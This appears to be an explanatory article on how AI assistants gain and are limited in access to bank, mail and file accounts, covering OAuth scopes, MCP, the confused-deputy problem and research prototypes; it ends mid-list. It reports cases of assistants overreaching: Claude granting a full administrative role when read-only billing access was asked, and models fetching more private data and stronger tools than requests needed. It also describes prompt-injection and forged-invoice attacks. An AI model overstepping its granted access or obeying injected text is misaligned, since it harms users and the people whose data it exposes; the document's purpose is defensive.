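# Privileges and permissions of AI assistants connected to payments, publishing and private files

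## What it means to connect an assistant to an account

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, which is a system that produces text in reply to text. A model can explain how to pay a bill but cannot pay it on its own. A connected assistant can, because its user has linked it to a service such as a mailbox, file store, bank or shop, where it acts with rights that belong to the user. This link is called a connector, and the assistant uses it to read or change data in the other service. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have connectors, though OpenAI calls them "apps".

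Reading a bank account through an assistant has become ordinary faster than paying from one. In 2023 people mostly used assistants to answer questions, and the private information an assistant handled was usually what the user had pasted into the chat. The Model Context Protocol (2024), an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data, appeared that November. In May 2025 Jarvis (2025), in *The Agentic Bank*, announced a connector for opening accounts and making payments at the British bank Griffin, although Griffin blocked the keys to live accounts. By 2026 OpenAI offered connectors that could both read from and write to Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. In May 2026 ChatGPT gained read-only access to American users' bank balances and transactions, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026). In August Fortune (2026)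 reported that customers of the German bank Scalable Capital could trade through Claude or ChatGPT if they approved each trade, but could not pay or withdraw money that way. Gemini got its own read-only link to bank accounts in November. By then assistants from OpenAI and Meta were shopping for their users, and United Airlines, Delta and Amazon had banned such shopping on their sites, as Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) noted.

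### One request, step by step

A user might type "pay the plumber's invoice in my mail" into the assistant product, the application on their phone or in their browser. The product sends the request to the model with a list of tools, including each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. A mail search tool might need a search term, while a payment tool might need a payee, an account number and an amount.

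The model's first output is then a tool call, which is a single request to a connector, with its parameters. Here it would be a search of the mail for "plumber invoice". The request is a short piece of structured text. The example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes contains little more than the name of a tool, "search", and one argument, the word "otters". Nothing has happened in any account yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself; other software carries out the request and returns the result. Every rule, automated check and approval prompt has to be applied between the request and its execution.

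The product hands the call to the mail connector, which presents a token (a revocable credential that stands in for the password) to the mail provider. The provider returns, say, three messages. The product adds their text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which requests the attachment. The attachment arrives the same way, and the conversation now contains an amount, £240, and an account number. The model then produces a third call, this time for the bank's connector. Griffin lists a tool for this step called "create-and-submit-payment". The product may show the user an approval prompt first. The bank applies its own limits and debits the account. The model receives the result and, with no more calls to make, writes that it has paid the plumber.

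That closing message does not prove that the action was completed. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* directs people who trade through ChatGPT to the provider's result or receipt, because neither an approval nor a message in the chat establishes that the provider completed the transaction.

So the payment involved a user, a model, an assistant product, two connectors and two services. In MCP's terms, the product is the "host", and each connector consists of a "client" inside the product and a "server" outside it, with one client to each server. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host enforces consent and keeps the full conversation, while each server should receive only the information it needs and should not see into the others. This protects privacy, since the bank doesn't need to read the user's mail. But it also means that only the product has both the payment details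 and the record of where they came from. The bank receives a payee, an account number and an amount, and can't tell whether the number came from the user, from last year's invoice or from a message that a swindler sent this morning.

A lot of software now works this way. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

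### Reading, writing and least privilege

Searching the mail and opening the attachment were read actions, which retrieve data. The payment was a write action, which creates, changes, sends, pays or deletes something. Some connectors offer only read actions. The tools on Anthropic's *Grasshopper Bank* page, for example, only list things such as accounts, documents and transactions. The PayPal connector in Anthropic's directory offers both, with tools for looking up an invoice or a transaction and tools for paying an order and creating a refund. A connector can also gain write actions later. When OpenAI added new actions, including write actions, to its Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox connectors, OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* warned that some users would have to reconnect and that administrators should review the wider scopes. A scope is the part of an account that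 a token opens.

A product cannot always tell whether a tool only reads data or also changes it. MCP lets a server's developer label each tool as read-only or destructive, and where the labels are missing, the product should assume that the tool changes data and may destroy some. But the labels are only hints. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post, a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, many servers have no labels, and products differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A label is good evidence of what a connector does if the user already trusts its developer, and almost no evidence otherwise.

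Such limits rest on the older idea of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access its present task needs. For the plumber's invoice, that would be the right to read one message and make one payment of a set amount to one payee. Connectors seldom grant such narrow access. Anthropic describes Claude as inheriting each person's permissions from the connected service, so connecting a file store gives Claude access, in principle, to every file that person can open. Where an organisation sets up a custom connector with a shared credential, the connector can reach whatever that credential can, which may be more than the user could see on their own. Organisations can reduce this access, for instance by letting Claude search and summarise mail but not send it, though this still leaves the whole mailbox open to a task that needed one message.

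Granting an assistant access task by task is difficult because the permissions it needs depend on what the user asks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem by comparison with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An assistant's purpose comes from the user's request. In the paper's example, the user tells the assistant to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that the job is finished. Least privilege here means access to that one issue, the right to write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the rest of the browser session. Nobody could have written that rule before the user typed the request, and it would have to change if the user then asked for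 a summary of the issue. The product can clear the conversation and work out new permissions, which is secure but loses everything the assistant had gathered. Or it can work them out with strangers' text still in the conversation, where that text may influence the result. The paper treats this as an open research problem, and vendors use coarse settings in the meantime.

### The confused deputy

Surplus access would matter less if only the user could direct it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how that condition failed at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same system directory as a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file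 to receive debugging output, and one day a user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No component had malfunctioned. The user didn't need permission to write to the billing file because the compiler had it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone leads it to use its legitimate authority for a purpose that authority was not meant to serve.

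The obvious fixes did not work well. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files, and blocking access to the whole directory would stop people who had legitimate reasons to use it. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

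The assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The user's authority at the bank corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the account number in the email corresponds to the file name. A swindler who emails an invoice in the plumber's name, with a different account number, has no access to the user's bank, but the assistant does, and its payment call passes every check the bank can make. The email might also contain text that tries to make the assistant follow the sender's instructions, which is called prompt injection, but a forged account number works without it. The product cannot simply forbid the assistant to act on what it reads, because the user asked it to take the amount from the email.

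Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability to an output file, and typing the name of the billing file would not open it. For payments, the nearest counterpart is probably a list of payees the user has already approved at the bank, from which the assistant picks without handling a raw account number. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a security company, recommends capabilities for AI systems on similar grounds. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly does without them. When a server needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it issues an identifier. For servers that require a login, the MCP guidance treats this identifier as a name and not a capability, with the caller's authorisation checked again on every call. This check stops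 outsiders, but it would not have stopped Tymshare's compiler, which had valid authorisation. Capabilities also have a limit. A new plumber is not yet an approved payee, so somebody still has to decide that the account number on the first invoice is right.

### Payments, publications and private files

An assistant's mistake does different kinds of harm depending on the account. If it reads a plumber's bill of £240 as £2,400 and pays it, the user is £2,160 short until the plumber or the bank returns the money, which may never happen if the payment went to a fraudster. Even then, the loss is a known amount that someone can repay. If the assistant posts the user's angry draft about the plumber on a public page, the user can delete the post but not the copies, and neighbours may already have read it. If the assistant emails the plumber a question about the bill and attaches a medical letter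 from the same folder, no money or files are lost, but the plumber learns about the user's illness. A bank can replace a leaked card number, but the user has no similar way to make a disclosed diagnosis private again.

For this reason, "read-only" access is less safe than it sounds. ChatGPT's finance feature cannot move money, pay bills or make trades, according to OpenAI, and Gemini's link to bank accounts has a similar limit. These limits protect the money, but the assistant could still reveal the balance if the same conversation includes a tool for sending mail. The March 2026 Model Context Protocol post makes the general point with a mail-search tool, whose safety depends on what other tools the assistant has.

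### Four questions to ask of any action

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives three reasons to review an action more closely: it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. The list omits Hardy's problem and doesn't specify who does the review. Four questions cover these issues for any kind of account.

1. Whose authority does the action use? For the plumber it is the user's authority at the bank; with a shared credential it may be a whole organisation's. It also helps to ask who supplied the parameters, because in the forged invoice the authority and the account number came from different people.
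2. Can anyone undo it? A new calendar entry takes a second to delete. A payment depends on the bank or the recipient, and a disclosure depends on nobody, since there is no procedure for it.
3. Who else does it affect? A mailbox holds other people's letters, and a public post can name people who never agreed to any connector. The user's consent does not cover them.
4. Who sees it before it takes effect? It may be the user, an automated check, or no one. Under the Model Context Protocol specification a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and the product should show the inputs before it sends them. Both are recommendations and not requirements, and for some connected accounts OpenAI offers a setting, "Allow all actions", under which supported actions run with no further prompt.

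## How an assistant gets access: passwords, tokens and scopes

A bank or mail provider carries out a tool call only if the call includes proof that someone entitled to grant access has granted it. People and organisations supply that proof in four main ways, which differ in how much access they give and who has to agree to it.

The crudest way to give an assistant access is to hand over a password, as some bank customers do. A password opens the whole account, so the user cannot restrict the assistant to reading, and the service cannot easily tell the assistant's logins from the user's own. OAuth, the standard behind the "Connect" button in most assistant products, replaces the password with a token limited to one user's account and a stated list of permissions, called scopes. ChatGPT's connectors work this way. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), each user signs in at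 the outside service and agrees to the scopes there, and ChatGPT never sees the password.

A shared credential serves a whole group and is often an API key, a fixed string that a service issues to a program. Anthropic lets the person who sets up a custom connector enter such a key, and Claude then sends it with every request, whoever is asking. Google's service accounts are similar. They belong to an application rather than a person, so no user has to consent.

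The fourth way is for an administrator to grant access. With Anthropic's "auto-connect", one person authorises a connector for the organisation, and every member has access from their first login. In OpenAI's version, an administrator signs in with privileged credentials, and ChatGPT then indexes the company's files and copies the list of who may open each one. This saves hundreds of people from going through the same setup screens, but an employee's assistant can be connected without their agreement.

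### The OAuth flow

Suppose the user wants an assistant to read their Gmail. The maker of the assistant product has already registered it with Google and received a client ID, which identifies the product. From there, as Google describes it, the flow goes like this:

1. The product sends the user's browser to a Google page, along with the client ID and the scopes it wants.
2. The user logs in to Google. A consent screen lists the permissions, and the user agrees or refuses.
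3. Google returns the browser to the product with an authorisation code.
4. The product exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
5. The product checks which scopes it received and switches off any feature that needs the missing ones.
6. The product attaches the access token to each request it sends to Gmail.
7. When the access token expires, the product presents the refresh token and gets a new access token. The user does nothing.

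Access tokens are typically "bearer" tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it, which is a good reason to make them expire quickly. The authorisation code can also be stolen, because it passes through the browser. The product therefore generates a one-time secret, sends only a value derived from it in step 1, and sends the secret itself in step 4, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main safeguard for products that run on the user's own device, where a permanent secret could not be kept confidential.

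The refresh token makes the access last, so an assistant that a user approved with one click on a consent screen in March can still get into the mailbox in November, even while the user is asleep.

Connectors often add a second round of the same flow. Of the 119 MCP servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 passed requests on to another service. The assistant product then holds a token for the MCP server, and the server holds a separate one for, say, GitHub. The current MCP access rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), require the product to name the server each token is for and forbid servers to accept or pass on tokens meant for another server. Otherwise a dishonest server could take a token it received and try it elsewhere.

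### What the product stores and the model never sees

ChatGPT keeps refresh tokens in encrypted storage, according to OpenAI's whitepaper. When a tool call needs an access token, the platform uses the refresh token to get one, holds it in memory while the call runs and discards it almost immediately, apart from some brief caching. Neither token enters the text that the model reads.

OpenAI says it chose this design because text hidden in an email can hardly make a model reveal a token it has never had. The design does protect against theft, though the evidence for this is OpenAI's own account of its system. It protects much less against misuse. An attacker who gets the model to request a payment doesn't need the token, because the product will attach it to the request. Hardy's compiler was likewise misused without giving away its right to write the billing file. A user who pastes a password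 or an API key into the chat also bypasses the protection, which depends on keeping credentials out of the chat.

### Inherited permissions

An assistant inherits its user's permissions, so an editing scope does not let it change a spreadsheet that the user can only view. Its access also changes when the user's permissions do. ChatGPT, for example, fetches most content when it receives a request, so if a colleague stops sharing a file with the user, ChatGPT can't retrieve it for the next query.

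But the limit is only as tight as the user's own access, and someone who has worked at a company for ten years can probably open thousands of files they have never looked at.

A shared credential doesn't tie an assistant's access to the permissions of the person using it. Suppose a company connects its personnel system to employees' assistants through a single key, so that staff can ask about their holiday allowance. If the key also opens salary records, every employee's assistant can reach them unless the connector or the assistant product adds its own limit. The personnel system can't set a limit for each employee because it receives only the key, which doesn't identify who is asking.

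Companies also worry that an employee might connect the firm's files to a personal assistant account. OpenAI lets a company claim its email domain. ChatGPT then blocks any workspace the company has not approved from linking an account on that domain. Anthropic offers a similar restriction on its Enterprise plan.

### What the Gmail and Drive scopes allow

The access a user grants on a consent screen depends on the scopes the assistant requests. Google publishes what each Gmail scope allows and classifies scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. Apps that request wider access to user data face stricter review.

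| Scope | What it allows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.labels | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send mail as the user | Sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text of messages | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Read all messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.insert | Add messages to the mailbox | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Restricted |
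| gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic | See and change settings and filters | Restricted |
| Full mailbox access | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail | Restricted |
| drive.file | See, edit, create and delete only the files the user has used with this product | Non-sensitive |
| drive.readonly | See and download all files | Restricted |
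| drive | See, edit, create and delete all files | Restricted |

No Gmail scope covers drafts alone. An assistant that should only prepare replies for the user to check must hold a token that can also send them, so any limit on sending has to be set elsewhere. Gmail scopes also can't restrict access by sender, date or subject, so an assistant that needs only the plumber's message must be given access to the whole mailbox. Google has some scopes for Gmail add-ons that work only while the add-on is running. These limit when the mailbox can be accessed, but they are of little use to an assistant that works outside Gmail.

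Google's scope classes are a poor guide to how much harm an assistant could do, because Google ranks scopes by the data they expose. Permission to send mail is in a lower class than permission to read it, although a message sent to the wrong person could easily harm the user more than having their mail read.

Drive has a narrow scope, drive.file, which covers only files the user has used with the product. Google recommends it, and its reviewers may tell a developer to use it in place of the broader scopes, according to Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*. It suits a product that edits one document, but it suits an assistant less well because people also ask assistants to find files they have never used with the product.

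Where several of these scopes would authorise the same operation, Google leaves the choice to the developer, not the user, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), a study of the scopes for 517 Google APIs (the interfaces through which programs use a service). Going by the descriptions in the table, any one of four scopes is enough to send an email. A consent screen therefore shows what the developer asked for, which may be more than the tool needs. Sometimes there is no single narrowest scope, because either of two would do and neither contains the other.

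### AC4A: access to one month or one flight

Even a careful developer can only choose from the scopes a service offers. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to create a calendar event. The user has to give the assistant access to the whole calendar interface, which also lets it read other events, change them or add new ones at any time. Even without an attacker, an assistant asked to find room for a meeting might delete an existing event, and the scope would allow it.

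AC4A is a prototype that attaches each permission to a resource and an action. The application arranges its resources as a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, so read access to 2026 includes 29 June 2026. The actions are usually read, write and create, and "create" allows new events without allowing changes to existing ones.

When an assistant calls an API, AC4A intercepts the call. A function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs from its inputs, and a second function subtracts those the user has granted. The call runs only if no permissions remain. For example, in an application that manages access by whole months, a request for events from 1 January to 15 February needs read access to both months. If the user has granted access only to January, AC4A blocks the call.

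Some assistants work through a browser, where they see pages instead of making named API calls. For these, a configuration file links parts of each page to the same resources and actions. The "Save" button in Outlook's calendar, for instance, needs write access to the date in the form. Before the assistant sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over any linked part the user hasn't given it access to. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, so a forgotten entry exposes data. With an API, the developer can choose to block unmapped calls by default, which is safer.

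Sharma and Grossman evaluate AC4A through two case studies. In the first, the assistant could neither read nor delete past tic-tac-toe games without permission. Read access let it only read them, and adding write access let it delete them. The second was a flight booking using Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Once the user had granted read access to June 2026 in the calendar, the assistant could look for free days that month, but AC4A stopped it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June. AC4A then blocked the booking of a particular flight until the user allowed it, and it blocked the credit card too. The same permissions worked through APIs and in the browser.

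The two authors triggered the forbidden requests themselves and report no error rates. The cases therefore show that AC4A can enforce a correctly written permission. It is still unknown whether AC4A would interfere with ordinary work or whether ordinary people would set it up properly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks stopped.

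Sharma and Grossman see upkeep as the main practical problem. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it, and a wrong entry may let the assistant see more than the user intended. AC4A also has no direct way to express a condition such as "check out if the total is below $200". Its permissions last until someone removes them, so write access granted for moving one event would also let the assistant later delete another event on the same day.

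### Who picks the permission

AC4A leaves open how to choose the right permissions. In one mode, a language model works out which permissions are missing and grants them on its own, but the paper describes this as insecure, with the log it keeps as the only security benefit.

A case from inside Anthropic suggests they are right to be wary. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. An automated check detected the mismatch and stopped the action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The broad role would presumably have included the billing data, so the access would have worked when someone tried it, and the error would have been hard to spot. Anthropic mentions no attacker, presents the case as one of three actions that the check prevented, and gives no rate for such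 errors.

Here the assistant was creating access for someone to use later. This is riskier than using access it already has, because any excess permissions it grants remain after the task ends.

### Finer standards and their adoption

The limits of scopes are clearest in payments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as AC4A, explains that a scope can authorise transfers but cannot limit that permission to a transfer of $100 to Bob. The researchers simulated calls that used a permitted tool with a different amount or recipient, and an ordinary scope check let every one through.

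An extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests is meant to close this gap. It includes the details of an action in the consent request, so the user could agree to pay the plumber £240 and nothing else. This looks well suited to a single payment. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would still need its own authorisation, so a task with many steps would require a series of confirmations. They also note that some values do not exist when the user consents. For example, the amount in "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase" depends on the balance Citi reports.

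Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, in which each service reads the user's task. A language model at the bank translates the task into the call the bank should expect, and the bank accepts only a call that matches. Services sign the values they supply, so the bank can check, for example, that a figure came from the balance at Citi. On their own benchmark, PAuth allowed all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls.

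The result depends on some large assumptions. The task must be unambiguous, the user must have reviewed it, and every participating service needs a language model that translates it correctly. I doubt

 it would stop a forged invoice, since the mail provider could truthfully sign that the account number came from the user's mailbox.

MCP's current rules rely on ordinary scopes and do not build on the Rich Authorization Requests standard. The product should request these scopes gradually. An assistant might start with the right to read files, and when it tries to save one, the server returns an error that names the missing scope. The product then sends the user back for further consent. This is known as step-up authorisation. But the product should request the new scope together with all the earlier ones, so access grows over time and nothing in the procedure reduces it. The Agentic AI Foundation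 explains the choice by saying that tasks run for a long time, span several systems and need further privileges along the way.

Many servers fall short of even this. MCP does not require authorisation, and neither did its first version. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% exposed their tools without requiring a credential, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses to anyone who connected. All 119 of the OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw. The team had excluded some servers from these tests, including those behind strict company controls, so the share with flaws is probably lower among OAuth servers in general. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports even lower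 adoption of OAuth, with 380 of 414 servers lacking it.

Neither sample represents the connectors that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their directories. The numbers are more relevant to people who add a custom connector by typing in its address, because that address could belong to any of these servers.

### Ending access

How quickly access ends after a user revokes it depends on how the service checks tokens. *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers, describes two designs. In the first, the service looks up each token in a database, so a revoked token fails at the next request. In the second, the token carries its own proof of validity and the service looks nothing up, so the token works until it expires and the service can only refuse to issue another. If that token lasts an hour, the assistant could keep reading for up to an hour after the user revokes access.

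OpenAI's whitepaper lists the usual triggers for revoking and deleting a token: someone deletes the user, the user or an administrator switches the connector off, or the user loses permission to the underlying resource. The product can also notify the service that the token is no longer needed. The revocation standard from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, explains that without this step a valid authorisation may survive without the user's knowledge. If a connector's server holds its own token for another service, disconnecting the assistant may not revoke that token, so it is safer to remove the connection at the mail provider or file store as well.

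Changing a password does not reliably cut off an assistant's access. Google revokes access and refresh tokens after a password change if they include mail scopes, as it announced in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016). A token that opens only Drive has no mail scope, so it probably keeps working. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* lists exceptions even for mail. Scripts built on Google's Apps Script keep their access, and mail sessions that are already open can continue until the access token expires, usually within an hour.

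A Google refresh token also stops working after six months without use, according to Nylas' *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, a help page from a company that connects software to mailboxes. An assistant that checks the mail every morning never reaches that limit. Google also allows one product at most 100 refresh tokens per account, and issuing another cancels the oldest without warning.

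A shared key isn't tied to one person, so it stays valid when an employee leaves. The organisation has to replace it, and every connector that uses the old key stops working until someone enters the new one.

Revoking an assistant's access does not delete the data it has already fetched. In ChatGPT, text from a connected account becomes part of the conversation and stays for as long as the workspace's retention settings allow. A custom connector's server may have kept copies, which OpenAI does not control. Changes the assistant made inside the account also remain. For example, a mail filter it created will keep sorting the user's mail after the token is revoked.

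## Rules that decide which actions may run

A token determines which requests a service will accept from an assistant product. Whether a particular tool call runs also depends on the user's own rights, the organisation's settings, the product's rules and sometimes fixed limits on the call's inputs. Each of these layers permits some calls and refuses others. The effective permission is the set of calls that all of them permit:

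*effective permission = token scope ∩ user's own rights ∩ organisation policy ∩ product policy ∩ parameter constraints*

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which keeps only what every set contains. Any layer can therefore block a call, and no other layer can override the block. If the credential is shared, its rights replace the user's own.

Each layer can allow or block a call, and some layers can also allow it only if the user approves. The strictest decision from any layer applies.

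### Sending a contract to an outside lawyer

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to "send the contract to our outside lawyer". The company has connected Gmail and Google Drive. The assistant finds the contract in Drive and the lawyer's address in an old message, then produces a call to a tool named "send_email" with the address, a short note and the file. With one plausible set of rules, the layers would treat the call like this:

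| Layer | Who sets it | What it checks here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scope | The product's developer requests it and the user consents | Does the token cover sending mail? | Permits |
| User's own rights | The company, through Gmail and Drive | Can the employee open the contract and send from this mailbox? | Permits |
| Organisation policy | The company's administrator | Does the employee's role include the mail connector, with sending switched on? | Permits, if the employee approves |
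| Product policy | The vendor | Does the product refuse this kind of action to everyone? | Permits |
| Parameter constraints | The company's administrator | Is the recipient at an approved domain? | Refuses |

The parameter constraint stops the message because the administrator has approved only the company's own domain. Other settings would stop it earlier. For example, Gmail would reject the call if the token allowed only reading.

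The employee's request to send the contract to the company's lawyer was legitimate, but a list of domains can't distinguish the lawyer from a swindler posing as one. The employee can send the contract by hand or ask the administrator to add the law firm's domain. Because the rule checks only the recipient and not the attachment, adding the domain would let the assistant send any file to anyone at the firm.

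The assistant might also share the contract with the lawyer's address through Drive, which a limit on "send_email" would not prevent. The administrator needs a similar limit on every action that can send a file outside the company.

Gmail and Drive enforce the first two layers themselves, so those apply whichever assistant the employee connects. The other three are part of the assistant product, and they can differ even between products from the same vendor. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's controls for custom connectors do not directly govern Codex, its coding product. In Workspace Agents, another OpenAI product, the person who builds each agent decides which actions it can take and when it asks for approval.

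### Why a fixed rule survives deception

OpenAI lets enterprise administrators set parameter constraints on an assistant's actions. One of its examples limits the "to" field of an email to approved domains. Another lets an assistant share Drive files only with people at the company's domain, and a third limits the GitHub repositories (project folders) from which it may fetch issues. Administrators can also limit which emails the assistant may search, for instance to those from approved senders.

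These rules hold even when an attacker deceives the model. A hidden instruction in an email might convince the model that the attacker is the company's lawyer. But ordinary software compares the address in the call with the approved pattern, and the attacker's address doesn't match. A model that judged each recipient would give weaker protection. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a probabilistic check refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can look for the remaining 1%.

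ChatGPT's model also receives the constraints in advance, so it can explain the problem to the employee and suggest a request that complies.

The protection depends on the pattern being correct. OpenAI's GitHub example, `^openai\/.*`, accepts only names that begin with "openai/". Without the slash, it would also accept a repository from an unrelated account called "openai-help". A correct pattern can still allow a wrong value, such as the wrong colleague's address. It also doesn't make the content safe to read, because strangers can often post issues in a company's public repositories.

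### Settings in Claude and ChatGPT

Most settings apply to a whole tool. In Claude, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can set each tool in a connector to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members can't override the choice. On Enterprise plans, a member's role can have its own limit, and the stricter setting applies, so a tool that the organisation always allows still needs approval if the role requires it. These role limits apply only to members with custom roles, so an owner who tests the settings from their own account may see looser rules than the staff do.

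An Anthropic course recommends that most organisations start with read-only access and add write access once a group's work shows a need for it. In its example, a company called Pluto gives every group read-only access to its drive and wiki, and the engineers' assistants can also file tickets. This applies least privilege by group, which is easier to manage than applying it by task, but it means an engineer's assistant can file tickets even during unrelated work.

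ChatGPT has separate controls for who can use a connector, what the connector can do and when ChatGPT asks for confirmation. Administrators can enable all of a connector's read actions, all its write actions or individual actions. They can then require confirmation before every action, only before writes, or only before important or sensitive actions, or they can allow broader use subject to OpenAI's safety checks. OpenAI says some users have similar options, including one that lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions itself. OpenAI also states in its whitepaper that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external write actions, which seems to conflict with the looser settings, so administrators who rely on confirmation may want to check which setting is active.

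Connectors also change after an administrator has reviewed them. In ChatGPT, the administrator can choose to enable all new actions, only new read actions or none. Switching on both read and write actions also sets future actions to be enabled automatically, so an administrator could end up allowing a tool that did not exist at the time of the review. Choosing "Disable new actions" later does not switch off actions that are already enabled.

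Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes the default settings for tools on its platform for developers who build their own assistants. Tools from MCP servers default to "always_ask", so a tool added to a server later can't run without approval. Claude's built-in tools default to "always_allow", which lets them run without approval, even though one of them runs commands on a computer. The defaults probably differ because Anthropic controls the built-in tools, while an outside developer can change an MCP server at any time.

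Developers can also choose "auto", which sends each call to an automated check on Anthropic's servers. If the check denies a call as high-risk, the developer's software can't override the denial. Changes to any policy apply only to new sessions, so a developer who tightens a rule after an incident has to deal separately with any session already running.

### What Claude in Chrome refuses

A vendor can also rule out an action for every user. Claude in Chrome operates websites through the user's browser, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the following whatever permissions the user has given:

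- making purchases or financial transactions
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- giving investment or financial advice
- executing trades or investment transactions
- modifying system files
- completing instructions from emails or web content

In August 2026 Anthropic also prohibited permanent deletion, such as emptying the trash or deleting emails. By November it had moved deletion to a list of actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode, along with changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. A vendor can withdraw such a prohibition, and users who relied on this one now have to refuse unwanted deletions themselves when asked for permission.

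Claude in Chrome's refusals apply only to that product. It won't pay a plumber through a bank's website, but the PayPal connector in Anthropic's directory has a tool for paying an order.

Some of the prohibitions could work as fixed rules. For example, software can block changes to system files by checking where each file is stored. Enforcing the ban on carrying out instructions from emails takes some judgement about why the assistant is acting, because the same tool call could result from the user's request or a stranger's message. Enforcement is therefore less certain than it is with a list of domains.

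### Least privilege when nobody writes the policy

Someone has to choose all these settings before the user types a request. That is too early to apply least privilege, because the right permissions depend on the request, as Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example showed, and requests are often vague.

When an assistant operates a browser, it is hard to tell from its clicks and keystrokes whether it is posting a comment or deleting a project, so rules are difficult to apply at that level. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages that the browser sends to the website. Those messages show what a click does, but the website's developers have to help explain them.

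Leaving the assistant to limit itself works poorly. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests in eight privacy-sensitive areas, and all seven retrieved more private data than the request authorised. The specificity of the request was the best predictor of how serious the excess was. Changing the models' randomness made little difference, so the excess was probably not just chance in individual runs.

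Models also choose more powerful tools than they need. They often did so in ToolPrivBench, a test discussed in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), especially after a temporary failure. One possible remedy is a standing instruction, such as the one in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), to prefer the lowest sufficient permissions and retry at the same level before moving up. But this is only advice, and an attacker who can mislead the model may get the model to ignore it.

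### Writing a policy from the request

Researchers have therefore tried generating a new policy for each request and having ordinary software enforce it. An action must then be allowed by this policy as well as by the existing rules. The policy could not override the company's domain rule to let the contract be sent, but in a company without that rule, it could let the assistant send the contract to the lawyer and no one else.

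*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype in which a language model writes the policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and information that the developer has marked as trusted, such as a list of email addresses. The model never sees the text of incoming messages, so an attacker can't use them to influence the policy. In one example, Alice asked the assistant to answer urgent work emails. The policy allowed it to send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not allow deletion.

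The two researchers tried Conseca on 20 office tasks. The assistant completed 14 on average without a policy, 12 with Conseca, and none under a fixed rule against all changes. They also planted an email asking the assistant to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That exception points to a difficulty, because when a user asks the assistant to follow an email's instructions, the right policy depends on text that the policy's author isn't allowed to read. The test used one planted email and invented data, so it is closer to a demonstration than a measurement of security.

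Progent deals with this by letting the policy change during the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. A language model writes a first policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
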